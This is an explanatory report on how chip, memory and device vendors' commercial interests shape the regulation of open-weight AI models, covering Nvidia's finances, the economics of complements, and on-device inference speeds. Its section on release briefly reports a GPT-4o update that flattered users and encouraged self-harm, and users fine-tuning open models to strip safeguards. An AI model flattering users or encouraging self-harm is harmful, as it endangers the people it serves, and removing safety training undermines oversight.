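# How hardware vendors' commercial interests limit the regulation of open-weight AI models

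## What are open-weight models, and who sells the hardware they run on?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Most well-known models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are closed, meaning the developer keeps the parameters and sells access, usually over the internet. A government that wants to change how a closed model behaves can go to the company that runs it, but no single company runs an open-weight model. Copies run on rented servers, office machines and home computers in many countries, and the firms that sold this hardware have a commercial interest in how governments regulate the models.

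### Weights and inference

A model's parameters, usually called weights, are numbers. A language model converts text into numbers, multiplies these by its weights in layer after layer, and ends with a probability for every word or word fragment (a "token") that might come next. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly adjust the weights until the predictions fit a huge body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review written for governments, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the trained model to get answers is called inference. It happens every time someone asks the model something, and it doesn't change the weights.

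Weights are also a file, sometimes a very large one. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope*, a blog post published that day, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes. That is about four and a half bits per weight, and enough to fill the memory of roughly a hundred laptops with 16 gigabytes each. (Much smaller open-weight models run on a single laptop or phone.) The successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has the same number of parameters but uses only about 104 billion of them at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The hardware must still have quick access to the rest, because the next token may need different ones. Inference therefore needs both fast arithmetic and a lot of memory, which are mostly sold by different companies.

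### Open-weight, open-source and closed

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts models into seven levels of access. Outsiders cannot use the most closed models at all, and they can use those at the next level only through an app. Programmers can call somewhat more open models from their own software through an interface known as an API, and can sometimes adjust them. In all these cases the developer keeps the weights. The remaining levels range from open-weight releases, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, to models whose weights, training data and code are free for any use.

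In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) proposed four labels for the open end of this range:

- "Weights Available AI" comes with free weights and the code to run them, under a licence that restricts use, for instance by commercial purpose or by country.
- "Open Weights AI" comes with the same files under a licence that lets anyone use, change and pass them on.
- "Open Source AI" adds the training code and the training data, except for data that the developer cannot legally or technically share and must describe instead.
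- "Open Source AI with Open Data" allows no such exception.

The labels are non-binding, and people still disagree about what they mean. When Meta released its first LLaMA model in 2023, many called it open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected that the licence ruled out commercial reuse. Young (2026), in *What's the difference between closed, open-source and open-weight AI?*, adds that many developers would not call a model open source unless its training data was also released, while some doubt that distributing such large datasets is practical.

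Kimi K3 belongs under the most restrictive of the four labels. Its licence requires a company that hosts models as a business, and whose group takes in more than $20 million in any twelve months, to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially (quoted in Willison, 2026). Moonshot could bring a claim under this clause against a large cloud company, but the clause does little to restrain an anonymous user who has a copy of the weights. For regulators, the four labels therefore have more in common than the dispute suggests, because the weights are publicly available under all of them.

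### What release changes

Kimi K3.1 Pro went from closed to open in under two weeks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the model's launch on the company's own apps and API and promised the weights by 4 November 2026. Moonshot could alter or withdraw the model until the weights were on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. After that, it could not alter or withdraw the copies that other people had made.

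*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b this way, because it is an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month. Hugging Face or the code-sharing site GitHub can delete a file, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a real barrier to casual misuse, but a determined user can find a copy elsewhere.

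Safeguards also weaken when a developer releases a model's weights. Developers of closed models often put filters around the model to catch dangerous requests and answers. These filters are separate programs, so anyone who runs the model on their own machine can leave them out. Refusals trained into the weights are harder to remove, because the user has to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of what it ought to refuse. Casper and colleagues report that users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. The developer of a closed model can watch for such abuse and close the account, but the developer of an open-weight model generally cannot see it.

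Harmful abilities are harder to bring out in a model that never learned them, so much of the research concerns the period before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites work in which removing harmful material from the training data resisted later tampering ten times better than defences added after training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot tried a similar method, cutting hacking data before it released K3.1 Pro's weights. The method is less dependable than the tenfold figure suggests. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, and another in which it did not work on gpt-oss. They leave open whether filtering can help with hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same skills.

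*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) prioritizes testing models before release for the worst misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm. No common rule requires this testing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares practice in the European Union, the United States, China and Britain, found no generally adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly.

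Users gain the control that developers give up. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines and send no patient data to a third party. Researchers can examine the model's internal workings, and a small company can adapt it to a language or trade that the large developers neglect. Users also give up less quality than they once did. The research group Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites Mozilla's figures that open models account for 20% of AI usage, measured in tokens, and 4% of revenue.

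### The hardware chain

A free model still needs hardware to run on. Dario Amodei, head of the closed-model developer Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "don't cost anything besides the compute needed to run them" (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, 2026). "Compute" means processing power, and several kinds of company earn money from it.

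The largest models run in data centres, mostly on chips from Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD. Both companies design chips and pay contract manufacturers, chiefly TSMC of Taiwan, to make them. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's regulatory filing, the biggest cloud companies ("hyperscale" buyers) accounted for $60.1 billion of the data-centre revenue. Smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises accounted for the other $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. "Edge computing", Nvidia's name for its business outside the data centre, brought in $8.2 billion, or 7% of total revenue.

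Each of these processors has fast memory beside it, which holds the weights while the model runs. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of this memory, and they also supply memory for PCs and phones. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro build processors, memory and cooling into machines that a customer can install.

Cloud companies buy those machines, or build their own, and rent them out. Several also design chips, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, which makes Google and Amazon both customers and competitors of Nvidia. Anyone may download an open-weight model, but few users have the equipment to run the largest ones, so most users of such a model can end up relying on a few cloud hosts. Analysts quoted in Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants* expected few users to run Kimi K3 on their own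 infrastructure, and the big cloud companies remain the main way for a company like Moonshot to reach business customers.

A separate group of companies supplies PCs and phones. Intel designs processors for PCs, MediaTek for phones and Qualcomm for both, while Apple designs the chips for its own devices. Arm, a British company, licenses the basic designs used in nearly all phone chips. Recent PC and phone chips usually include a neural processing unit (NPU), which does neural network arithmetic using little power. An NPU helps a device do inference itself, without sending the user's request to a data centre. The industry calls this on-device AI. The finished devices come from brands such as Lenovo and HP for PCs, and Samsung and Apple for phones.

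TechNode reports that the Chinese company Huawei has announced support for running K3.1 Pro on its Atlas and Ascend systems. At least one current open-weight model therefore does not depend on American chips.

Some companies have several roles in this market. Apple designs chips and sells the devices around them, and Samsung makes memory as well as phones. Nvidia has moved furthest beyond hardware. In June 2026 it released Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model with 550 billion parameters, and by November it had announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face. In July it also signed a public letter asking Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on downloadable models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) lists Dell, Microsoft, IBM and Meta among the other signatories, and notes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had not signed when the letter came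 out. Google sells computing power but also has a closed model to protect.

### Where a government could act

A rule on open-weight models has to bind somebody, and there are five main candidates.

1. **The developer, before release.** A law could require safety tests before the weights go out, as Amodei proposes for any sufficiently powerful model, open or closed.
2. **The sites that host the files.** A government could order Hugging Face or GitHub to take a model down, which would hinder new users more than those who already have a copy.
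3. **The companies that use a model.** The US Commerce Department considered a step of this kind in 2025, when it discussed putting several Chinese AI developers on its Entity List and so barring American firms from their models without a licence.
4. **Public purchasing.** Government departments could refuse to buy products or services that contain certain models.
5. **The chip or the device.** Governments can require licences for the export of chips, or could oblige makers to build in a control over what their hardware will run.

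The last of these regulates hardware vendors directly. The others affect them indirectly, because a rule that makes open-weight models scarcer or riskier to use can change how much hardware customers buy, and from whom. Nvidia gains from open-weight models because they spread demand for its chips beyond a handful of large AI developers, as Reuters explains in *Trump Saw Nvidia's Huang As Protector of Open-Weight AI Models, Report* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). A compulsory control in every new laptop would burden Intel, Qualcomm and Lenovo but affect only a small part of Nvidia's sales.

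The same Reuters story suggests that such interests can reach the highest level of government. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that President Donald Trump and Vice President JD Vance had personally intervened in Nvidia's November 2026 decision to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive, convinced that only he protected American open-weight models. The remaining questions are which vendors would lose from a rule at each of the five points and whether they can stop it.

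## Why would a chip designer want AI models to be free?

Anyone who buys an answer from an AI model pays for both the model and the computing that runs it, usually in a single price that the companies behind the service divide. If the model gets cheaper, customers buy more answers, and the hardware seller can also charge more for its part. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, made the argument about volume to Axios in July 2026, saying, "Whenever there's more use, you'll have to sell a lot more NVIDIA computers" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *As Washington panics about Chinese AI*). On price, *Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, notes that cheaper models could leave more of AI's revenue for the hardware.

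### Complements

Two products are complements when a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other, as with cars and petrol. In his 1838 book *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*, the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed how sellers of complements set prices. He imagined one monopolist selling copper and another selling zinc to customers who wanted the metals only to make brass. When the copper seller raises its price, some customers stop buying both metals. The copper seller doesn't bear the zinc seller's loss, so it charges more than a single owner of both metals would. The zinc seller does the same, and together they earn less than the single owner would.

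In his 2002 essay *Strategy Letter V*, the software developer and writer Joel Spolsky wrote, "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." To commoditize a product is to make it so cheap and interchangeable that nobody earns much from selling it. In his example, Microsoft licensed its operating system to every PC maker that wanted it. The PC makers then had to compete with one another on price, while Microsoft did not.

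### A worked example

Suppose one company sells a model, another sells chips, and every answer needs one unit of each. The number of answers customers buy is 100 minus the total price, so at a total price of 60 they buy 40. Neither company has any costs.

If the model seller charges *m* per answer and the chip seller charges *c*, customers buy 100 − *m* − *c* answers. The chip seller earns *c* × (100 − *m* − *c*), which is greatest when *c* is half of (100 − *m*). Likewise, the model seller earns the most when *m* is half of (100 − *c*). Both conditions hold only when each company charges 33.3. Customers then pay 66.7 per answer and buy 33.3 answers, and each company earns 1,111.

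Suppose someone then releases an equally good model for free. With *m* at zero, the chip seller's best price is 50. Customers pay less than before and buy 50 answers, so the chip seller earns 2,500, which is more than the two companies previously earned together. The chip seller gains 1,389, so it could pay to build the free model and still profit if the model cost less than that.

A model doesn't have to be free for this to work. At a model price of 10, the chip seller charges 45 and earns 2,025. Current open-weight models vary in price. For a million tokens of output, Quiroz-Gutierrez gives prices, including computing, of $50 for Anthropic's closed Fable 5, $15 for Kimi K3 and 87 cents for DeepSeek V4, another Chinese open-weight model. Large hosts may also have to share revenue with Moonshot, so K3 is a cheap complement but not quite free.

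The example simplifies a great deal. Nvidia has costs and rivals, although it reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to October 2026. It kept about three quarters of its revenue after the direct cost of its products, which a company under heavy price competition could not do. The labs (the companies that develop the leading models) also compete with one another. If they competed hard enough, closed models would become cheap too, and the chip seller would gain much of what it gains from open ones.

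### When the lab is also a customer

The example also leaves out training, for which closed labs buy or rent enormous numbers of chips. Suppose the model seller spends all of its 1,111 on chips for training. The chip seller then gets 2,222, half from customers and half from the model seller, but it would still prefer the model to be free.

Closed labs, however, can spend more than they earn because investors give them money. If that money doubles the lab's spending on chips, the chip seller gets 3,333 and prefers the closed lab. The seller starts to prefer the closed lab when the lab spends 1,389 on chips, or 1.25 times its revenue.

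| Case | Model price | Chip price | Answers sold | Chip seller's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, lab buys no chips | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 1,111 |
| Closed model, lab spends its revenue on chips | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 2,222 |
| Free model | 0 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Closed model, lab spends twice its revenue on chips | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 3,333 |

This example assumes that the developer of the free model buys no chips. In practice, it also needs chips for training, which would raise the 2,500 figure and give the chip designer less reason to prefer the closed lab.

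### Which case fits 2026?

Investors paid for much of the computing that AI companies bought in 2026. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told analysts in August that venture capital funding for AI had passed $400 billion in the first half of the year, and that roughly 70% of such money is spent on compute (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business...*). That implies about $280 billion for compute, compared with Nvidia's total revenue of $177.8 billion over the two quarters that ended in late July. The comparison is loose, because companies do not spend all their money in the half-year they raise it, and some of it goes to start-ups that build on open models. But the labs probably could not have ordered so many chips out of their own earnings.

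Nvidia adds its own credit to the investors' money. In August 2026 it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of obligations for a data-centre campus in Ohio. The campus will run almost exclusively on Nvidia's equipment, and OpenAI will lease it for 20 years. Peddie reports in *Nvidia financial results for Q2'26–FY'27* that Kress said each generation of hardware installed there could bring Nvidia $150 billion to $200 billion. The guarantees take effect in phases, starting in Nvidia's 2029 financial year, and shrink as OpenAI pays its rent.

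Nvidia also buys shares in its customers. AllMind AI, a financial news aggregator, reported in late 2025 that Nvidia had agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Nvidia's holdings in private companies rose from $22.3 billion in January 2026 to $43.4 billion in April, according to its balance sheet. Its holdings in listed companies rose from $12.9 billion in January to $42.8 billion in July, according to OpenCapital's copy of a later filing. Neither total separates closed labs from the other companies Nvidia backs.

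The last row of the table fits 2026 best. Nvidia would probably earn more in a world of closed labs with generous investors than in a world of free models. But it doesn't have to choose, and open models protect it if the investors lose patience. In the example, the chip seller's income falls from 3,333 to 2,222 when a lab can spend only what it earns, and the free model is then better for the seller.

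Some of the people responsible for Nvidia's finances have worried about how reliable this demand is. Estrada (2026), in *With Jensen Huang back as CEO*, cites reports that Kress raised concerns internally in the spring about Nvidia's backing of loans to AI start-ups that buy its chips, including how it chose the borrowers and valued the guarantees. Kathryn Harrigan of Columbia Business School told Estrada that such support makes it harder to judge what demand would be without it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission is investigating Nvidia's accounting, though the investigation's precise focus is unclear.

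Open models could also help cause the loss they protect against. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* points out that plentiful open models could squeeze the margins of OpenAI and Anthropic just as both prepare to go public. Nvidia owns part of Anthropic, and if OpenAI stopped paying its rent, Nvidia could owe a great deal of money in Ohio. Nvidia therefore has good reason to want open models to spread without ruining the closed labs. Its public position, that the world needs both kinds, fits these financial interests.

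### Buyers with no chips of their own

Nvidia's largest customers are trying to depend on it less. Meta has designed its own chip, the MTIA, Google has the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium. When these companies run AI models on their own chips, they don't need Nvidia's. The Information's *Nvidia's Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers* argues that Huang has good reason to finance new customers, since some of the few he relies on may cut back. Three direct customers supplied 16%, 15% and 13% of Nvidia's revenue in the first half of its 2027 financial year, according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026). Direct customers can be server makers that sell on to others, so these shares don't show exactly who ends up with the chips.

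Open-weight models can create a different sort of customer. Tom's Hardware describes company server rooms, regional clouds and other scattered sites that run downloaded models and have no TPU or Trainium to use instead of Nvidia's chips. A bank that wants a closed model will usually send its requests to the developer or a large cloud company, which chooses the chips. If the bank downloads an open-weight model, it has to find the hardware itself and will probably buy or rent Nvidia's.

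Huang said at the CES trade show in January 2026 that open models generate one in every four tokens. That is close to Mozilla's estimate of their share of usage, which was five times their share of revenue. A chip designer should want a complement that people use heavily and pay little for.

Nvidia's sales offer some support for this. S&P Global (2026) reports that, in the quarter to July 2026, revenue from smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises rose 138% in a year to $40.3 billion, while hyperscale revenue rose 102% to $48.7 billion. Kress said the buyers outside the hyperscale group include governments, regional clouds and data centres cut off from the internet. She also named Together AI, which rents out open models, among nearly 20 young companies whose sales now exceed $1 billion a year. Nvidia had earlier named Together AI, Baseten, DeepInfra and Fireworks AI as companies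 that run open models on its Blackwell chips.

The venture investor Tunguz calculated that hyperscale companies' share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue had fallen from 59% to 55%, and noted that other buyers had accounted for most of the growth for the first time. In the following quarter, however, hyperscale companies accounted for about 61% of the growth, and their share rose to 56%.

Nvidia's revenue categories also do not separate open models from closed ones. Hyperscale companies host open-weight models, and can run them on chips they design themselves if they adapt the software. Peddie notes that some of the revenue outside the hyperscale category comes from hyperscale companies that run AI clouds. Closed models can also run on a customer's own premises. In the spring of 2026 Nvidia announced a preview of Google's closed Gemini models running on Nvidia chips in Google Distributed Cloud,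 which customers can install on site. The many buyers outside the hyperscale companies clearly matter to Nvidia, but its accounts do not show how many of them bought chips to run open models.

### Nemotron and the 26 billion dollars

In the worked example, the chip seller could afford to fund the free model itself. Nvidia does this with Nemotron, its family of open-weight language models. *Wired* reported in 2026, from the company's filings, that Nvidia planned to spend $26 billion on open-weight models over five years. That comes to $5.2 billion a year, less than Nvidia's average weekly revenue in the quarter to October 2026.

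Some of this money may come back to Nvidia through chip sales, because the cloud companies it rents capacity from are among the biggest buyers of its chips. Kress said in August that Nvidia's cloud rental agreements, worth $29 billion, and its data-centre leases support research of every kind, from chip design to Nemotron. That makes spending on open models hard to separate from Nvidia's other research spending.

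Nvidia has published more than 500 models and 250 datasets on Hugging Face, more than any other contributor, according to its announcement that it would buy the site. Earlier in 2026 it also launched the Nemotron Coalition, a group of AI companies that develop open models with it. Nvidia's models have not yet matched the best Chinese ones. Tom's Hardware reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 47.7 on an index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis, compared with 53.9 for Kimi K2.6, the predecessor of K3. Until Nemotron catches up, the best free complement to Nvidia's chips comes from China, which helps explain why Huang has defended American companies' use of Chinese models.

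Nvidia is paying $12.93 billion for Hugging Face and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. It is also in talks to acquire or invest more in Reflection AI, an open-model developer it already backs, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The Hugging Face purchase and the planned $26 billion bring Nvidia's commitments to open models to about $39 billion. Its guarantees for OpenAI's campus alone could reach $105 billion, although Nvidia would pay only if OpenAI defaults.

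### Open models, closed CUDA

Nvidia is much less open with its own software. Programmers run calculations on its chips using CUDA, a set of tools that Nvidia has developed since 2006. CUDA works only on Nvidia's chips, and its licence forbids users from reverse-engineering its output to run it on a competitor's chips. When Huang promoted the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights, readers of Tom's Hardware noticed the contrast, and one challenged him to open Nvidia's software too, as a sign of good faith.

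The contrast follows directly from Spolsky's advice to make the *other* product interchangeable, even though it looks hypocritical. Spolsky's essay gives Sun Microsystems as a warning. Sun sold expensive computers but promoted Java, a programming language whose programs ran on any company's machines. Spolsky found this strange because it made Sun's own product easier to replace. Nvidia would run the same risk if it opened CUDA. In the worked example, a second company with an equally good chip would force the chip price down towards cost, and most of the 2,500 would go to the customers.

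Open weights slightly weaken Nvidia's hold on the market, even while CUDA stays closed. Anyone who has the weights can adapt the model to another chip without asking its developer, as Huawei has done with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nvidia therefore gains from open models only while its chips remain the easiest to run them on.

Hugging Face matters because it is where developers often decide how to run a model. Huang has promised that they will not have to use Nvidia's chips. Stan reports that the US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI and a way to hurt its rivals. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) raises the milder possibility that Nvidia will steer developers towards its own products. It could do that without breaking Huang's promise, for example by making Nvidia hardware the default.

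### Why chip shares fell

Investors have twice reacted as if good open models were bad for chip makers. On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any US company up to then. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks the main chip companies, fell about 9%. Chip shares fell again in July 2026 after Moonshot released Kimi K3.

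In January 2025, investors' main fear was that AI labs might not need so many chips, because DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run for the model underlying R1 at less than $6 million. An efficient model affects a chip seller differently from a free one. In the free-model example, chips cost 50 each and customers buy 50 answers. If a more efficient model needs half a chip per answer instead of one, and the chip's price stays the same, an answer costs 25. Customers then buy 75 answers but only 37.5 chips, and the chip seller's income drops from 2,500 to 1,875.

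The result depends on the starting price. If chips cost 80, customers buy only 20 answers and the chip seller earns 1,600. Halving the chips per answer cuts the cost of an answer to 40. Customers then buy 60 answers, which take 30 chips, and the chip seller earns 2,400. Greater efficiency thus helps the chip seller when answers are so expensive that a lower price attracts many new users. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. Nvidia seems to count on this effect. It advertises that firms running open models on Blackwell have cut their costs by up to ten times, and it would have little reason to do so if it expected usage to stay the same.

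The falls in Nvidia's share price may also reflect the labs' dependence on investors. If the labs were spending far more than they earned, a good free model threatened investors' reason for funding them. In the example, going from an investor-funded closed lab to a free model takes the chip seller from 3,333 to 2,500, a loss of a quarter. An investor could therefore accept Huang's argument about complements and still sell Nvidia's shares when a strong open model appears.

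Nvidia's sales rose from about $39 billion in the quarter that ended the day before the January 2025 crash to $68.1 billion a year later, and to $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026. DeepSeek's release did not reduce demand for chips in the way investors feared. The growth is weaker evidence that open models increased demand, because the closed labs were buying chips on a huge scale throughout. In August 2026 Huang credited several leading labs, AI start-ups and "a thriving open-model ecosystem" together.

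### AMD, Intel and the memory makers

AMD sells the same kind of chip as Nvidia and also gains when models are cheap. It has an extra reason to like open weights, because its engineers can adapt a public model to AMD's chips without waiting for a closed lab to decide the work is worthwhile. AMD is trying to win customers away from CUDA, which is closed, and its own alternative, ROCm, is largely open source. AMD's chips have also often had more memory than Nvidia's. The MI300X launched with 192 gigabytes when Nvidia's H100 had 80, so a large model needed fewer of them. But AMD has a deal with a closed lab too. According to AllMind AI, OpenAI agreed to install AMD chips drawing six gigawatts of power and received warrants (rights to buy AMD shares) that depend on reaching agreed milestones.

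Intel has less to gain in the data centre, where it sells few of the specialized chips that run large models. It does sell general-purpose processors, which AI servers also need and which can run small open-weight models without specialized chips. Nvidia agreed in 2025 to invest $5 billion in Intel, so the two companies' interests now overlap more.

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron sell memory to almost every AI chip designer. Nvidia's chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium all need fast memory, so the memory makers lose little when a customer switches from one chip to another. These companies gain when open models spread, because each separate installation has to hold its own copy of the weights, even if few people use it, whereas a central service can share one copy among many users. A single copy of Kimi K3's weights takes up 1.56 terabytes, more than the combined memory of five Nvidia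 Blackwell Ultra chips, which have 288 gigabytes each.

For now, memory makers hardly need the extra business. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter of 2026, and Kress said the money was mainly for memory. Peddie says high memory prices were already reducing consumer PC sales. While memory is this scarce, a new buyer of AI servers mostly raises prices for other customers, including PC and phone makers.

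## What can phones and PCs run, and what do their makers gain from it?

An ordinary phone or laptop can run a language model with up to about 8 billion parameters and generate text at least as fast as most people read. Apple, Google and Microsoft build their own small models for such devices, so a company can sell on-device AI without relying on open weights. Companies that sell powerful desktop machines for AI do rely on them, because the leading labs don't let people download their best models, and customers usually have only open-weight models to run.

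### How an NPU works

Nearly all the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying a weight by an input and adding the result to a running total. A computer's main processor (the CPU) can do this, but much of its circuitry serves other kinds of instruction. An NPU contains thousands of small multipliers, often in a grid where each one passes its running total to the next, which saves power because the chip rarely has to store intermediate results. The multipliers also work on short numbers, such as 8-bit integers, which need much less circuitry than the 32-bit numbers common in other software.

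Makers advertise an NPU's speed in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second, and count a multiplication and an addition as two operations. An NPU with 16,384 multipliers running at 1.22 billion cycles per second can do 16,384 × 2 × 1.22 billion operations per second, or about 40 TOPS.

This is a peak figure, which assumes that every multiplier is busy in every cycle, and it depends on how many bits each number has. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (Cai, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested four phones with Qualcomm chips. On the Xiaomi 15, a 2024 model, the NPU reached 16 TOPS with 8-bit integers and 8 TOPS with 16-bit numbers. The phone's graphics processor reached about 4 TOPS with 16-bit numbers, and its CPU stayed below 0.4.

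### Why memory is the tighter limit

Most small models use every weight once to generate each token. The weights are far too large to fit in the processor's fast internal memory, so the chip has to fetch them from main memory again for each token. How fast the model generates text therefore depends on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the memory can deliver per second.

Developers often round a model's weights to 4 bits each, a step known as quantization. A model with 8 billion parameters then takes up 4 GB. A laptop with Apple's M4 chip can read 120 GB from memory per second. It has to read all the weights for each token, so it can write at most 30 tokens per second.

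Generating a token takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 16 billion operations in total. A 40-TOPS NPU could do that 2,500 times per second, so at 30 tokens per second it is using just over 1% of its capacity. Doubling the memory bandwidth would double the speed, but an 80-TOPS NPU would generate text no faster.

Long conversations slow the laptop further, because the software stores intermediate results for every earlier token (the key-value cache) and rereads them all to generate each new one. For Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, the cache takes about 131 kilobytes per token at 16-bit precision. A 32,000-token conversation adds 4.2 GB to the data read for each new token, which cuts the limit from 30 tokens per second to about 15.

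An NPU is much more useful for reading a prompt than for writing a reply. It can process hundreds of prompt tokens together, so it uses each weight it fetches in hundreds of multiplications. Cai and colleagues found that the Xiaomi 15's NPU read 1,021 tokens per second but wrote only 13.6 when running a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The setting they used also made the model about 20% worse on a standard measure of text prediction. The phone's main processor and graphics chip could draw 57 to 60 GB per second from memory, which would allow a model of this size to write about 17 tokens per second.

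Developers may find ways to use the idle multipliers. *Efficient On-Device Diffusion LLM Inference with Mobile NPU* (2026) tries diffusion language models, which refine a block of tokens at once instead of generating them one by one. If such models became common, TOPS would better predict how fast a phone can generate text.

A device must also have enough memory to hold the model. A trillion parameters at 4 bits each take about 500 GB. Most consumer laptops have 8 or 16 GB, which the operating system and other programs share (Ackerman, *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here*, 2026). *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) estimates that compressed versions of Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, two of the larger open-weight models, need an Apple Mac Studio with 192 to 512 GB. Even 512 GB would hold less than a third of Kimi K3.

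Models that use only part of their weights for each token, as Kimi K3.1 Pro does, need less bandwidth for their size. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 26B uses about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters at a time. *OpenJarvis* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma generated 43.5 tokens per second on a desktop with AMD's Ryzen AI Max processor, while Qwen3.5-27B, which is about the same size but uses all its weights, generated only 7 tokens per second. Models that use only part of their weights therefore suit machines with a lot of fairly slow memory, and AMD, Apple and Nvidia all now sell such machines.

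### Measured speeds

The table below combines one phone result from Cai and colleagues, using 4-bit weights, with desktop results from Saad-Falcon and colleagues, using 8-bit weights. Prices are from April 2026, and those for the two graphics cards exclude the rest of the computer.

| Hardware | Memory | Price | Model | Tokens written per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OnePlus 15 phone | 16 GB | – | Qwen2.5-7B | 16.8 |
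| Apple Mac Mini M4 | 24 GB | $999 | Qwen3.5-9B | 9.5 |
| AMD Radeon RX 9070 XT graphics card | 16 GB | $599 | Qwen3.5-9B | 50.5 |
| Intel Arc Pro B70 graphics card | 32 GB | $949 | Qwen3.5-27B | 16.6 |
| AMD Ryzen AI Max desktop | 128 GB | $1,999 | Nemotron Super 120B | 16.7 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 GB | $4,699 | Nemotron Super 120B | 17.8 |
| Apple Mac Studio M4 Max | 128 GB | $3,499 | Nemotron Super 120B | 40.0 |

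The Mac Mini's result fits the calculation above. Nine billion parameters at 8 bits take 9 GB, so memory bandwidth of 120 GB per second allows at most 13 tokens per second, and the machine reached about 70% of that. The Radeon card generated tokens five times as fast because graphics cards have much faster memory, although usually less of it.

Ten tokens per second is fast enough for someone reading an answer as it appears, but slow for models that reason at length first. A model that writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning at that speed makes its user wait more than three minutes. Long documents can also be slow to process. The Mac Mini took 90 seconds to read a prompt of about 32,000 tokens, whereas the Radeon card took less than two seconds.

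Cheap laptops can run only smaller models. *LLMersion* (2026), a proposal for low-cost language tutoring at home, cites measurements of 5 to 15 tokens per second for a 3-billion-parameter model on entry-level laptop processors. The measurements come from enthusiasts' tables, and no formal benchmark yet exists for such machines.

Researchers disagree about how much the NPU helps with writing, in both speed and energy use. Cai and colleagues found that the CPU was usually faster, while *How Far Are We From On-Device VLM Inference?* (2026) found that neither was consistently faster. *EnerInfer* (2026) reports that most commercial on-device systems use NPUs, partly for their energy efficiency. But on the OnePlus 15, Cai and colleagues found that a small model running on the NPU through Qualcomm's software used about three times as much energy per written token as it did on the CPU. Another program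 got the NPU's energy use slightly below the CPU's, but made the model less accurate. The NPU's advantage therefore depends heavily on the software, and its advertised TOPS figure is a poor guide to how well a language model will run.

### How far behind are the models that fit?

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single top gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings, has no newer estimate for consumer hardware. The true lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. Saad-Falcon and colleagues gave the same range in May 2026 for two families of open-weight models on personal-assistant tasks, on hardware that ran models of up to 128 billion parameters.

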